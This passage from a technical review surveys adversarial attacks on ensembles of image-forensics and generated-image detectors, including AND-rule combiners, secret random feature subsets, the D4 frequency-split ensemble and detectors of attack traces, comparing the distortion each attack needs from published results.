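A combiner with a rounded acceptance region gives its highest score at the centre of the region. Suppose that all three members score images on the same scale, and a higher score always points to an authentic image. Suppose also that authentic images score 2 on average from each member, and that the combiner accepts any image whose scores lie within a distance of 2 from the point (2, 2, 2).

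The combiner accepts an image that scores 1 from every member because its distance is 1.7. If every member's score rises to 3.5, the distance grows to 2.6 and the combiner rejects the image, even though higher scores indicate greater confidence that it is authentic. In a two-dimensional example from Biggio and colleagues, the same effect leaves holes in the middle of the authentic region, where the members' scores are highest.

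This matters most to an attacker who wants a wide safety margin. A higher percentile always requires a higher score against a two-class detector, but an attacker can reach the rounded combiner's highest confidence with quite ordinary scores from its member classifiers. Lorch and colleagues think this explains why the combined classifier performs worse than the two-class detector at higher margins. When they plotted the attacked images, those with wider margins had moved towards the middle of the region.

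Rejecting unusually high scores could help, since an unfamiliar combination of scores may mean that something is wrong with the image. Lorch and colleagues accept this in principle but argue that such scores are hard for attackers to reach anyway, so the rule mainly rejects authentic images that the member classifiers recognise easily.

### Accepting an image only if all three members do

The repair keeps the three members and replaces the combiner with a logical-AND rule. The analyst first divides each score by its standard deviation among authentic training images, so that no member dominates because of its scale. The analyst also reverses the sign of the manipulated-only score, so that a higher value indicates an authentic image on all three scores. The analyst then sets a threshold for each score so that 1% of authentic training images fall below it. The rule accepts an image only if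 all three scores are above their thresholds.

Each cut excludes about 200 of the 19,975 authentic training patches. Together, the cuts exclude between 200 and 600, depending on how much the three groups overlap, so the false alarm rate on the training images is between 1% and 3%. The analyst can move any of the cuts, or set one to 0 to restore that member's own boundary.

These cuts address all three faults. The scaling prevents the combiner from ignoring a member, and an image can't make up for one very bad score with two good ones. The scores also have no upper limit, so greater confidence from the members never counts against an image. The acceptance region remains closed in the space of image features, because an image far from all authentic training images fails the authentic-only cut.

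A strict rule of this kind is hard to test fairly. Its output jumps from "reject" to "accept", so an attack that follows the slope of the output has nothing to follow, and the rule may look safer than it is. Lorch and colleagues therefore used a smooth version, which accepts an image if

σ(s(d₁ − t₁)) × σ(s(d₂ − t₂)) × σ(s(d₃ − t₃)) ≥ b,

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the scaled scores, t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the cuts, and b is now the threshold for the final decision. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 exactly at the cut. The steepness s controls how quickly it rises, and Lorch and colleagues used a value of 5 in their illustration.

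If each score lies 0.2 above its cut, each factor is σ(5 × 0.2) = σ(1), or about 0.73. The three factors multiply to about 0.39, so the smooth rule rejects the image at b = 0.5, even though the strict rule would accept it. The table compares this with other cases.

| Scores relative to their cuts | Product | Strict rule | Smooth rule, b = 0.5 | Smooth rule, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.39 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
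| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.55 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.61 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 1, 1, −0.1 | 0.37 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 1, 1, −0.5 | 0.07 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

With b at 0.5, a single score below its cut is always enough to reject the image, because that score's factor is less than 0.5 and the others cannot exceed 1. A lower b lets the rule accept an image that narrowly fails one cut if the other scores are well above theirs. In their experiments, Lorch and colleagues chose b so that the repaired classifier rejected the same share of authentic validation images as the original combiner.

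### How much the repair helps

The repaired classifier was 99.76% accurate on unattacked test patches, compared with 99.88% for the original, a difference of about six errors in 5,000 patches. The table compares the distortion needed to fool the repaired classifier on the resizing task with the figures given earlier.

| Margin | Repaired classifier | Compared with the original | Compared with the two-class detector | Authentic-only member fooled | Manipulated-only member fooled |
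|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.264 | +18% | +37% | 83% | 85% |
| 1 | 0.280 | +19% | −1% | 99% | 98% |
| 25 | 0.306 | +14% | +1% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.343 | +20% | +7% | 100% | 100% |
| 75 | 0.407 | +33% | +20% | 100% | 100% |
| 90 | 0.476 | +45% | +34% | 99% | 99% |

The repair clearly improves on the original combiner at every margin. From margin 25 upwards, every successful attack had to fool all three members, as the design intended. At margin 90, one of the 100 attacks failed. At margin 0, the authentic-only detector still recognised 17 of the attacked images that the rule accepted. This can happen because the cuts can differ from the members' own thresholds and because a low b allows a narrow failure.

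The advantage over the two-class detector is less consistent. At margins 1 and 25 the two are practically equal, although Lorch and colleagues count margin 1 as a slight loss and margin 25 as a gain. This is because the combined detector has to divide its allowed false alarms among its members. Suppose an analyst tolerates 100 false alarms in 10,000 photographs. A two-class detector can raise its threshold until it rejects 100 photographs. Under the AND rule, some of those 100 are photographs that the one-class members reject, so the rule has to accept slightly lower two-class scores.

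The large gain at margin 0 also depends partly on where the thresholds are set. The two-class detector made no errors on the test patches, so its threshold could be stricter. For the resizing task, an analyst willing to reject 1% of authentic images could tighten that threshold alone until an attacker needed a distortion of 0.282, more than the repaired classifier requires at margin 0. The AND rule would still have the advantage of rejecting unfamiliar images, such as cartoons, that a two-class detector may accept.

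The repaired classifier has a clear lead from margin 50 upwards. Analysts would not normally set a threshold that high, since it would reject at least half of all authentic photographs. But attackers may aim that high if they expect the image to be recompressed or have only a surrogate to work with, and the AND rule forces them to distort the image considerably more to get there. Lorch and colleagues measured only the distortion, though, and did not test whether images with equal percentile margins survive compression or transfer equally well.

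Even the largest of these distortions, an error of 0.476, is roughly equivalent to changing 23% of the pixels by one grey level, which no viewer would notice.

### When one member is inaccurate

The AND rule also improved the blur detector, where scaling let the one-class scores affect the decision again. Median filtering was harder because the authentic-only detector had an accuracy of only 0.95 and rejected many authentic patches. The original combined classifier accepted most of those patches and reached 0.9992. To match its low false alarm rate, the AND rule had to accept images that the authentic-only detector rejected with low confidence, which enlarged the rule's acceptance region.

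As a result, the repaired median-filtering detector was easier to fool at margin 0 than both the two-class detector and the original combined detector, which was the most robust. At margin 1, the repaired detector was more robust than the original but still less robust than the two-class detector. At higher margins, it also became more robust than the two-class detector.

Accepting an image only if every detector accepts it raises the false alarm rate but lowers the rate of missed detections. Suppose three detectors make independent errors, and each rejects 2% of authentic images and accepts 10% of manipulated ones. Combined, they reject 5.9% of authentic images and accept only 0.1% of manipulated ones. The 0.1% figure doesn't apply to an attacker who tries to fool all three detectors at once.

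Detectors combined by an AND rule should therefore avoid false alarms, even if they miss more manipulated images. Lorch and colleagues propose this for future work, since another detector may catch what one misses. The 2019 error weights for the authentic-only detector favoured a small region, so they would have to be reversed.

### Comparison with a neural network

Lorch and colleagues also trained EfficientNet-B0, a widely used convolutional network, on the same patches. It made no errors on unattacked images in any of the three tasks but was much easier to fool.

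| Task | Distortion at margin 0 | Distortion at margin 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 0.041 | 0.072 |
| Median filtering | 0.024 | 0.076 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.026 | 0.058 |

For resizing, an attack on the repaired classifier at margin 0 needed a distortion of 0.264, more than six times as much as an attack on the network. In a patch of 262,144 pixels, this is equivalent to changing about 18,000 pixels by one grey level, compared with roughly 440 for the network.

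Most of this difference comes from replacing the network with a two-class support vector machine that uses the same SPAM features as the combined detector. Fooling that machine alone already takes a distortion of 0.193, which is 4.7 times what the network requires. Adding the one-class members and the AND rule multiplies the required distortion by only another 1.4. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the older features than for the combination, at least against a network with no defence of its own.

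Lorch and colleagues suggest applying the AND rule to several neural networks with different architectures, because an attack on one forensic network often fails against a network with a different architecture. An attacker who knows all the networks could still attack them together, as Eddoubi and colleagues did, so the benefit would depend on how much more distortion the joint attack required.

### A version built from neural networks

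A neural-network version of the one-and-a-half-class classifier already existed, but for computer networks rather than images. In *Employing Deep Ensemble Learning for Improving the Security of Computer Networks* (2022), Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues used a convolutional network as the two-class member and two autoencoders as the one-class members, one trained on normal traffic and the other on malicious traffic. They tested it on two public data sets. One of them, N-BaIoT, contains traffic from nine internet-connected devices, including attacks by two kinds of botnet.

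Their system differs from the original design in its last stage, where the combiner, a small neural network, receives 2,752 internal values from the three members instead of three scores. The combiner learns from both classes, so it is a two-class detector, and its acceptance region is not guaranteed to be closed. The autoencoders supply only their compressed descriptions of the input, not their reconstruction errors, which could show that an input is unfamiliar.

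Attacks on the convolutional network alone nearly always fooled it, but at most 0.84% of the resulting inputs fooled the combined system. When the attacks targeted the whole system, most failed completely or almost completely, but two methods that search more carefully for a small change did much better.

| Attack on the whole system | Success on N-BaIoT | Success on RIPE Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 41% | 20% |
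| Carlini and Wagner | 30–32% | 20–22% |
| Projected gradient descent | Failed | 10% |
| DeepFool | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Nowroozi and colleagues consider the system secure if fewer than half of the attacks succeed. That standard is generous, since an attacker who succeeds 41% of the time needs only two or three attempts on average. How much the attacker knew is also unclear, because the paper assumes perfect knowledge in one place and describes the same tests as black-box in another. The system has no AND rule, so its results don't show whether the repair would work with neural networks.

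The three faults and the repair have no known independent replication. Lorch's doctoral thesis, *Reliable Machine Learning Methods in Image Forensics* (2023), reports the same findings, but Lorch is also the paper's first author. The evidence for the AND rule therefore comes from one group, one collection of photographs and three simple manipulations, all tested with SPAM features.

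## Ensembles that hide or divide the features

Under the AND rule, an attacker must fool all three members of a combined detector, but the members that Lorch and colleagues tested all measured the same SPAM features, so one small change to the pixels could shift all three scores. Designers have tried to prevent this by keeping the detector's choice of features secret or by giving each member a separate set of features.

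### A random subset as a secret key

The 686 SPAM features contain far more information than a detector needs to recognise a simple manipulation. In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, Chen, Tondi and colleagues used this surplus to make a detector harder to attack. The analyst picks k of the n features at random, trains a detector only on those and keeps the choice secret, like a cryptographic key. The attacker knows the full list of features, the training images and the type of detector, but can't submit images to see the verdicts. There are about 10³⁸ ways to choose 20 features out of 686, so the attacker can't realistically guess the subset. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker targets a detector with all n features and hopes that the attack transfers to the analyst's detector.

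They analyse this with a simplified model. The features of an image form a vector v with a normal distribution, centred on u for manipulated images and on −u for authentic ones, with the same covariance matrix Σ for both. (The paper calls the manipulated class H0, the reverse of the usage here.) If the two classes are equally common, the best detector reports manipulation whenever

wᵀv > 0, where w = Σ⁻¹u.

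The detector's error probability is Φ(−z), where z = √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With only k features, z falls to √η · z, where η is the share of uᵀΣ⁻¹u that the chosen features retain.

The cheapest attack on the full detector moves the features straight towards its boundary:

v* = v − α (wᵀv / ‖w‖²) w.

With α = 1 the image lands exactly on the boundary, and a larger α adds a safety margin. A lemma in the paper gives the mean and variance of the secret detector's score after this attack. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the lemma implies that the secret detector misses an attacked image with probability

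Φ( z(α − 1) / √(1/η + α² − 2α) ).

One of the paper's simulations uses n = 300 and z = 4. If all 300 features are equally informative, η is k/300 and the formulas give these values:

| Features used | Missed without attack | Missed, α = 1.2 | Missed, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 150 | 0.2% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| 1 | 41% | 52% | 59% |

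Secrecy helps against the smaller step but hardly at all against the larger one, α = 2, which reflects the image across the boundary. When the features are independent with equal variance, the reflected images have exactly the same distribution as authentic ones, so no subset of features can be used to tell them apart.

Real features depend on each other, which helps the analyst. Suppose two features average 1 and 0.5 in manipulated images and −1 and −0.5 in authentic ones, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Since the two usually rise and fall together, the difference between them is especially informative, and the smallest change that fools a detector using both lowers the first feature and raises the second. With α = 2, this attack moves an average manipulated image from (1, 0.5) to about (0.17, 1.11), and the detector accepts it as authentic. A detector that uses either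 feature alone still classifies the image as manipulated, and the second feature is stronger evidence of manipulation than before the attack.

In simulations with correlated features, Chen and colleagues found that the attack often pointed in nearly the wrong direction for the secret detector, so a larger α helped the attacker much less. The effect was strongest when the features had similar variances, which is a reason to divide each feature by its standard deviation before training.

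The lemma covers only an attacker who uses the smallest attack on the full detector. In the two-feature example, lowering both features to 0 would bring the image to the boundary of all three possible detectors, but would move it a little over twice as far as that smallest attack. More generally, subtracting 2u from the features of every manipulated image gives those features the same distribution as in authentic images, however the features are correlated. In this model, secrecy increases the distortion an attack needs but can't stop an attacker who accepts the extra distortion.

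### Contrast enhancement and median filtering

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 RAISE photographs, using 1,400 for training and 600 for testing. They trained one support vector machine to detect contrast enhancement and three others to detect median filtering with blocks of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels. With all 686 SPAM features, all four classified every unattacked test image correctly and every attacked image incorrectly.

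They then trained detectors on 100 random subsets of each size. Detectors with one random feature detected contrast enhancement about 80% of the time and the smallest median filter about 70% of the time. With 20 features, the detectors missed only 1.3% of the contrast-enhanced images and none of the median-filtered ones, with almost no false alarms.

When an attacker altered the pixels to fool the full detector, the 20-feature detectors missed between 36% and 55% of the contrast-enhanced images and between 29% and 59% of the median-filtered ones. The rate depended on the attack's safety margin, which was set by stopping when the full detector's estimated probability of manipulation had fallen to 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1. The paper concludes that the attacker succeeds less than 40% of the time, which seems to hold only for the smallest margin. The largest margin added little distortion, raising the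 mean squared error from about 0.23 to 0.41 for contrast enhancement and from 0.14 to 0.25 for median filtering.

The experiments also confirmed the benefit of scaling the features. In one test, the attacker could change the feature values of contrast-enhanced images directly, without having to find pixels that produce them. With scaled features, the attack began to fail once the detector left out roughly 90 of the 686 features, or nearly 300 at the largest margin. Without scaling, the detector had to leave out more features for the same protection, especially with the two larger median filters.

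### Random features from a neural network

In *Effectiveness of Random Deep Feature Selection for Securing Image Manipulation Detectors*, Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to features learned by a neural network. They trained a convolutional network to detect a manipulation, kept its convolutional layers, and discarded the final layers that turn their output into a decision. The convolutional layers produce 1,728 numbers per image in one of the two networks they used and 3,200 in the other. The researchers then trained a new final stage, either a small neural network or a support vector machine, on a random subset of these numbers. The attacker knew everything about the original network but did not know that the analyst had replaced part of it.

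The table compares selected results for the network with 1,728 features when its final stage uses all of them and when it uses 30. The tasks are reducing an image to 0.8 of its size and median filtering with 5 × 5 blocks. Accuracy under attack covers manipulated images only.

| Final stage, task and attack | All features, unattacked | All features, attacked | 30 features, unattacked | 30 features, attacked |
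|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, resizing, fast gradient sign | 98.0% | 0.6% | 97.0% | 43.4% |
| Neural network, median filtering, L-BFGS | 99.0% | 39.7% | 96.8% | 56.1% |
| Neural network, median filtering, projected gradient descent | 99.0% | 81.9% | 96.8% | 79.7% |
| Support vector machine, resizing, fast gradient sign | 95.1% | 31.0% | 92.8% | 70.1% |
| Support vector machine, median filtering, projected gradient descent | 98.0% | 29.6% | 94.5% | 63.3% |

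Where the attack worked well against the full set of features, hiding most of them usually helped, but it lowered accuracy on unattacked images by one to four percentage points. In the third row, retraining the final stage had already stopped most of the attacks, and selecting features gave no further protection. The retrained stage had the same structure as the original and learned from a subset of the same images. With the other network, random selection made the resizing detector worse. Its accuracy under the fast gradient sign attack fell from 75.2% with all features to 65.5% with 30, and its accuracy on unattacked images fell from 100% to 92.7%.

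Barni and colleagues write that replacing the final network with a support vector machine reduced the attacker's success further. Their figures support this for resizing but not for median filtering. With all 1,728 features, the support vector machine recognised 29.6% of the median-filtered images attacked with projected gradient descent, while the retrained network recognised 81.9%.

An attack that fails after a change as minor as retraining probably left the image only just across the original decision boundary. Barni and colleagues doubted that a wider margin would reliably make attacks stronger, but Li and colleagues showed a year later that it could help them transfer much better between forensic networks. The success of retraining in 2019 is therefore weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who uses a wide margin.

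### If the subset leaks, or the attacker averages over many

An attacker who learns the secret subset has perfect knowledge of an ordinary detector with few features. Chen and colleagues did not test this case, but their model suggests that the attack could become easier than if the analyst had used every feature. If the features are independent and equally informative, the distance from an average manipulated image to the boundary grows with the square root of the number of features, so the distance for a detector with 20 of 686 features would be about a sixth of that for the full detector. If the features are correlated, using fewer can make the attack easier or harder. In the two-feature example, fooling a detector that uses only the first feature takes about twice the change needed to fool one that uses both.

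If someone notices a leak, the analyst can draw a new subset and retrain. An attacker who can submit images and see the verdicts might also learn about the subset without a leak, but the model excludes this possibility by assumption.

Someone who knows about the defence but not the key can train many detectors on their own random feature subsets and attack the detectors' average output. A change that fools most of these detectors may also fool the secret one. Chen and colleagues tried this with 50 and 100 substitute detectors, and the attack was more effective with 100. It did about as well as the attack on the full detector for contrast enhancement, but always did worse for median filtering.

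They conclude that the defence holds up against more elaborate attacks, but the test was narrow. It used unscaled features and changed feature values directly, and the attack was still improving between 50 and 100 substitutes. An attacker could also require nearly all the substitutes to accept the image, which averaging doesn't do. Barni and colleagues left testing the averaging attack on the neural-network version for future work.

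### Giving each member its own frequencies

Dividing the features among the members doesn't rely on secrecy in the same way. In *D4*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022) built such an ensemble to recognise generated images. They first apply the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, called frequency components. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 50,176 of them in each colour channel. Each component goes to exactly one of four neural networks, and the other three receive a zero in its place.

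Dividing the frequency components among the members only works if the evidence is redundant. If the traces of generation lay in one narrow band of frequencies, only the member that received this band could detect them, and the other three would perform at chance. Hooda and colleagues tested for redundancy by training a simple network on smaller and smaller random subsets of the components, and found that about 6% of them were enough for good detection. The same test with random subsets of pixels failed, because the traces are spread much less evenly among pixels.

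A random division could still leave one member with mostly fragile components, making it easy to attack. To avoid this, Hooda and colleagues attacked a set of generated images and measured how much each component contributed to the attack's success. They ranked the components by this measure and assigned them to the members in turn, so that the components ranked 1, 5 and 9 went to one member and those ranked 2, 6 and 10 to the next. They also trained each member on attacked images.

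The members then vote, and *D4* analyses two voting rules. Under at-least-one voting, the system classifies an image as generated if any member does, which is the AND rule from the previous section applied to votes. Under majority voting, at least half of the members must classify it as generated. Hooda and colleagues don't specify which rule produced their main results, although the rules differ in how many members an attacker must fool and how many false alarms they cause.

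### Why separate inputs leave fewer ways to attack

The theoretical argument counts the directions in which a small change fools a detector. Let g be the slope of a member's error with respect to the image, and suppose that the member fails once its error has risen by γ. A change r then works if rᵀg ≥ γ. If the length of r may not exceed ε, earlier work by Tramèr and colleagues showed that the number of mutually perpendicular changes that work is at most

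ε²‖g‖² / γ².

Two members with separate frequencies have perpendicular slopes, because no component affects both. Under at-least-one voting, the attacker has to fool all n members with one change. If the members are equally robust, the limit becomes

ε²‖g‖² / (nγ²).

An attacker who has 40 such directions against a single member has ten against an ensemble of four. For attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, a second lemma divides the number of directions by n² instead of n, where n is the number of members.

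These formulas are less general than the paper suggests. The proof for at-least-one voting proves only an upper limit when the members differ in robustness, though the paper presents it as an exact number. For majority voting, the lemma assumes that the attacker must fool half of the members. But under the rule as defined, two votes out of four are enough to label an image as generated, so the attacker has to fool three members.

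Having fewer directions matters most to an attacker who searches without gradients, since an attacker who can calculate them needs only one direction. Separate inputs even simplify that calculation, because the attacker can work out a change for each of the four members within that member's own frequencies and add the changes together. Apart from rounding effects, no change affects another member's input. The squared distortions also add, so fooling four equally robust members requires twice the root-mean-square distortion of fooling one.

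### D4 under attack

Hooda and colleagues tested attackers who could submit images and see the verdicts but knew nothing about the ensemble's members. Each attack could make up to 50,000 submissions per image, which would cost roughly $50 to $75 on a commercial service. The total change to an image, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, could be at most 10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, this allows a typical change of about 6.6 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

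The table shows how often six attacks succeeded on 100 generated pictures of bedrooms. EnsembleDet and ARDD-AT are earlier ensembles whose members have different architectures but receive the same pixels. ARDD-AT also trains its members on attacked images.

| Attack | EnsembleDet | ARDD-AT | D4 with one member | D4 with four members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 100% | 91% | 93% | 28% |
| HSJA | 100% | 23% | 11% | 3% |
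| QEBA | 100% | 97% | 53% | 2% |
| Triangle | 77% | 18% | 51% | 0% |
| Boundary | 100% | 19% | 6% | 8% |
| SignOPT | 100% | 43% | 10% | 8% |

The four-member system did much better against the strongest attack, and the improvement also held for two other generators. Attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time on images from one and never on images from the other. Detectors trained on bedroom images also resisted attacks on generated faces, which succeeded between 0% and 28% of the time.

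Dividing the frequencies lowered average precision on unattacked bedrooms from 98% to 93%. Average precision is 100% when every generated image scores higher than every real one. It fell to between 59% and 67% on images from three generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator, that were absent from the training data. Added noise reduced average precision from 93% to 78%.

A detector that labels most real photographs as generated would be hard to attack, and Hooda and colleagues report no false alarm rate that would rule this out for D4. Average precision can't rule it out either, because it doesn't depend on the threshold that determines whether an attack succeeds. They also don't compare D4 with an ensemble of four equally trained networks that all receive the full spectrum, so some of the gain over a single network may come from having four networks rather than from separating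 their inputs.

*D4* leaves defence against an attacker with full knowledge to future work, but an appendix gives one hint from a different task, classifying the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten kinds of object. When a gradient attack could change each pixel by at most one level, the four-member system was 59.8% accurate, compared with 1.7% for the single member. At four levels, the protection almost disappeared, with accuracies of 1.2% and 0.1%. Hooda and colleagues know of no similarly redundant features for that task, so results could be better on generated images.

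### Three combined defences that failed

Five years before *D4*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge and designed a separate attack for each of three combinations. They tested on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, rather than on forensic images.

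Feature squeezing compares a classifier's output for the original image with its outputs for two simplified copies. One copy has fewer colour levels, which removes small changes to many pixels. The other is smoothed with a median filter, which removes large changes to a few pixels. If the outputs differ too much, the system flags the image. The inventors had reported 99.74% accuracy against attackers who ignored the defence. Warren He and colleagues instead searched for changes that survived both simplifications, and found them for every image.

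| Average distortion needed | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colour levels only | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing only | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Each figure is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On digits, attacking the combination required 23% more distortion than attacking its stronger part. On photographs it required less, probably because the search against colour reduction alone had missed some smaller changes that would have worked. He and his colleagues call all these distortions small, but on a digit of 28 × 28 pixels, 4.76 corresponds to a typical change of about 43 grey levels per pixel.

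Another defence combined one classifier for all ten digits with 20 specialists, each trained on either a subset of digits that attacks tend to confuse or the remaining digits. Its designers expected that no attack could fool every classifier. Warren He and colleagues found images that the general classifier and every relevant specialist labelled as the same wrong digit. Fooling the ensemble took 81% more distortion than fooling an undefended classifier.

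The last combination, which is closest to a forensic ensemble, joins three detectors of adversarial images and flags an image if any of them does. One detector examines the pixels, another the inner layers of the classifier, and the third its final hidden layer. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors took a distortion of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the classifier alone. Even a distortion of 0.18 typically changes each pixel value by less than one level.

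He and colleagues also attacked each detector separately and tested the resulting images on the other two. The table names each detector after the first author on the paper that introduced it.

| Attack made against | Also fooled Gong | Also fooled Metzen | Also fooled Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong (pixels) | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen (inner layers) | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman (final hidden layer) | 21% | 18% | 100% |

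They suggest that this transfer explains why the combination added so little. It can only partly explain it, since attacks on the Feinman detector fooled each of the other two only about a fifth of the time. The joint attack succeeded because it targeted all three detectors together. Low transfer between detectors therefore doesn't prove that a combination is secure.

### Different members with shared weaknesses

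Members with different architectures can still rely on the same fragile traces if they learn from the same images. The cost of fooling two members together depends on the angle between their slopes. If each member alone requires a change of length 1, and the cosine of the angle is c, fooling both requires a change of length

√(2 / (1 + c)).

If the slopes are the same (c = 1), the second member doesn't increase the distortion an attacker needs. If they are perpendicular (c = 0), the attacker needs 41% more distortion, and if they partly oppose each other (c = −0.5), twice as much. This is only a linear approximation, but it shows that two members can look quite different and still add little security.

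D4 guarantees perpendicular gradients, which removes the shared weaknesses that make transfer easy. It doesn't make the gradients oppose each other, which would force the attacker to trade success against one member for failure against another, and it doesn't counter the kind of joint attack He and colleagues used. He and colleagues gave their attacker everything, including the random feature selection that Chen and colleagues keep secret. Their result therefore has little bearing on random selection while the secret holds, but applies fully once it leaks.

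The members of recent forensic ensembles can perform very differently on ordinary images. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports tests on about 97,000 images covering 31 kinds of fake. One member, built on the general-purpose image network DINOv3, had an AUC of 0.211 on a set of face swaps, where two other members reached 0.95. Another member fell to 0.586 on a kind of fake that the DINOv3 member detected with an AUC of 0.992. The full ensemble never fell below 0.85. In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026), averaging the outputs of two face-forgery detectors that rely on different cues raised the AUC to 0.94, from about 0.91 for the better detector alone.

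These gains were measured on images that nobody had altered to fool the ensemble, so they may not hold under attack. When one member misses an ordinary face swap, the evidence that the other members rely on is still there, but an attacker can change that evidence too. Seo and Jung (2026), in *MIG-COW*, built an attack to do this by combining the direction of change that several known detectors share with the directions specific to each. It succeeded 99.96% of the time against these detectors, even though they included both convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process images quite differently. Against the hidden detectors in a public competition, it succeeded only 7.16% of the time, although it had the best overall score there. In that test, not knowing the detectors hindered the attacker far more than their variety did. Secrecy isn't always so effective, as the transfer results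 of Eddoubi and colleagues showed.

Adding many more members mainly increases the time and distortion an attack needs. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) combined 22 classifiers of everyday photographs, each of which first transformed the image, for example by rotating, shifting or compressing it. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence added changes aimed at one member after another until a majority failed. This fooled the vote for 7.4% of images when the change was limited to 5% of the image's magnitude, and for 71.8% when the limit was 27.5%. The strongest attack took about 34 seconds per image, 170 times as long as an attack that ignored the defence. But the attacker used a simple one-step method to produce each change, and He and colleagues had warned that such methods can fail where a more careful search succeeds. A good attacker would therefore probably need less distortion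 and time than Meng and colleagues report.

No later attack designed specifically against D4 is known, perhaps only because few researchers study the question. Demchenko and colleagues note that far more research goes into new detectors of generated images than into how well they resist attack. *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency* (2023), published after *D4*, describes changes that bring the overall statistics of a generated image closer to those of natural images. Images altered this way to fool a detector that examines pixels also fooled detectors that examine frequencies, and did so more often than images from the attacks used for comparison. Such changes could get around D4's division of the frequencies by weakening the evidence in all four groups at once. Hooda and colleagues tested only a simpler attack of this kind, which subtracts the typical peaks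 in the spectrum of generated images. D4's average precision stayed almost unchanged at 92%.

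## Adding a detector that looks for traces of the attack

Most of the ensembles described so far look for traces of the manipulation. An analyst can also run a separate detector that looks for traces of the attempt to hide it. Hiding a manipulation means changing the image again, and Nowroozi and colleagues note in their survey that these changes also leave traces.

Stretching an image's contrast spreads its grey levels apart, leaving some levels that no pixel has. A forger can fill these gaps by adding slight noise. The number of pixels at each grey level then looks normal, but the noise has changed how neighbouring pixels differ. Nowroozi and colleagues report that such attacks failed against a contrast detector that counted pairs of values instead of single values, and that counting pairs made the attacks' traces easy to see.

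### First and second digits

JPEG software describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels by 64 numbers, called DCT coefficients, which give the strengths of different wave patterns. In ordinary images the first significant digits of these coefficients roughly follow Benford's law, under which a number begins with the digit d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d). About 30.1% begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and 4.6% with 9. Compressing an image a second time disturbs these proportions, so a forger who edits a JPEG file and saves it again leaves a trace in the first digits.

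The forger can remove the trace by changing some of the coefficients. Suppose that 361 of 1,000 coefficients begin with 1 and 116 with 2, where Benford's law predicts 301 and 176. The forger has to turn 60 leading ones into twos, and to keep the distortion low will choose numbers such as 17, 18 and 19 and change them to 20. This corrects the first digits but gives all 60 changed numbers a second digit of 0. The image now has about 180 zeros in second place, where Benford's law predicts about 120, with a chance variation of about 10.

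Lorch and colleagues cite *A second look at first significant digit histogram restoration* (Kirchner and Chakraborty, 2015) for this side effect. *Compression Forensics Beyond The First Significant Digit* (Chakraborty and Kirchner, 2016) examined second digits in unattacked images. For some of the 64 wave patterns, the second digits follow Benford's law so closely that they distinguish never-compressed images from decompressed JPEG images even at the highest quality setting, 100. Second digits also helped detect repeated compression on their own, but added nothing to a classifier that already used first digits. This redundancy is useful under attack because the second digits still contain the evidence after a forger has repaired only the first.

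A forger who expects this check can repair the second digits too, but this adds distortion. The analyst can then check the third digits, and so on.

### A steganalysis filter tested on handwritten digits

Hidden messages and adversarial attacks both change many individual pixels slightly. Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, therefore borrowed a simple method from steganalysis, the search for hidden messages. It predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours:

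prediction = ½ × (sum of the four direct neighbours) − ¼ × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours).

The prediction is exact in flat areas, on even gradients and along straight horizontal or vertical edges. A pixel that someone has changed on its own will differ from it. The detector averages the differences over all n pixels of the image,

score = (1/n) Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − predictionᵢ),

where xᵢ is the value of pixel i. The weight wᵢ is proportional to 1/(5 + σᵢ²), and σᵢ² is the variance of the surrounding pixels, so busy areas count for less.

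If an attack raises one pixel on a black background by 80 grey levels, the filter still predicts 0 for that pixel. The difference of 80, multiplied by the pixel's weight of 1/5, adds 16 to the sum. The change also affects the predictions for the eight neighbours, but their weights fall to 1/705 because their surroundings vary more, so together they subtract only about 0.1 from the sum.

Schöttle and colleagues tested the filter on MNIST's handwritten digits, using two existing neural networks, one with ordinary training and one retrained on attacked digits. They attacked all 10,000 test digits with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the pixels a small step in the direction that increases the network's error but keeps each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. They tried 50 values for this distance, from 1% to 50% of the range from black to white. The detector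 flags a digit if its score exceeds the highest score among 50,000 unattacked training digits. It never flagged an unattacked test digit.

| Largest change per pixel | In grey levels | Flagged, attack on ordinary network | Flagged, attack on retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 26 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 15% | 38 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 51 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 77 | 100% | 4.7% |
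| 35% | 89 | 100% | 32.0% |
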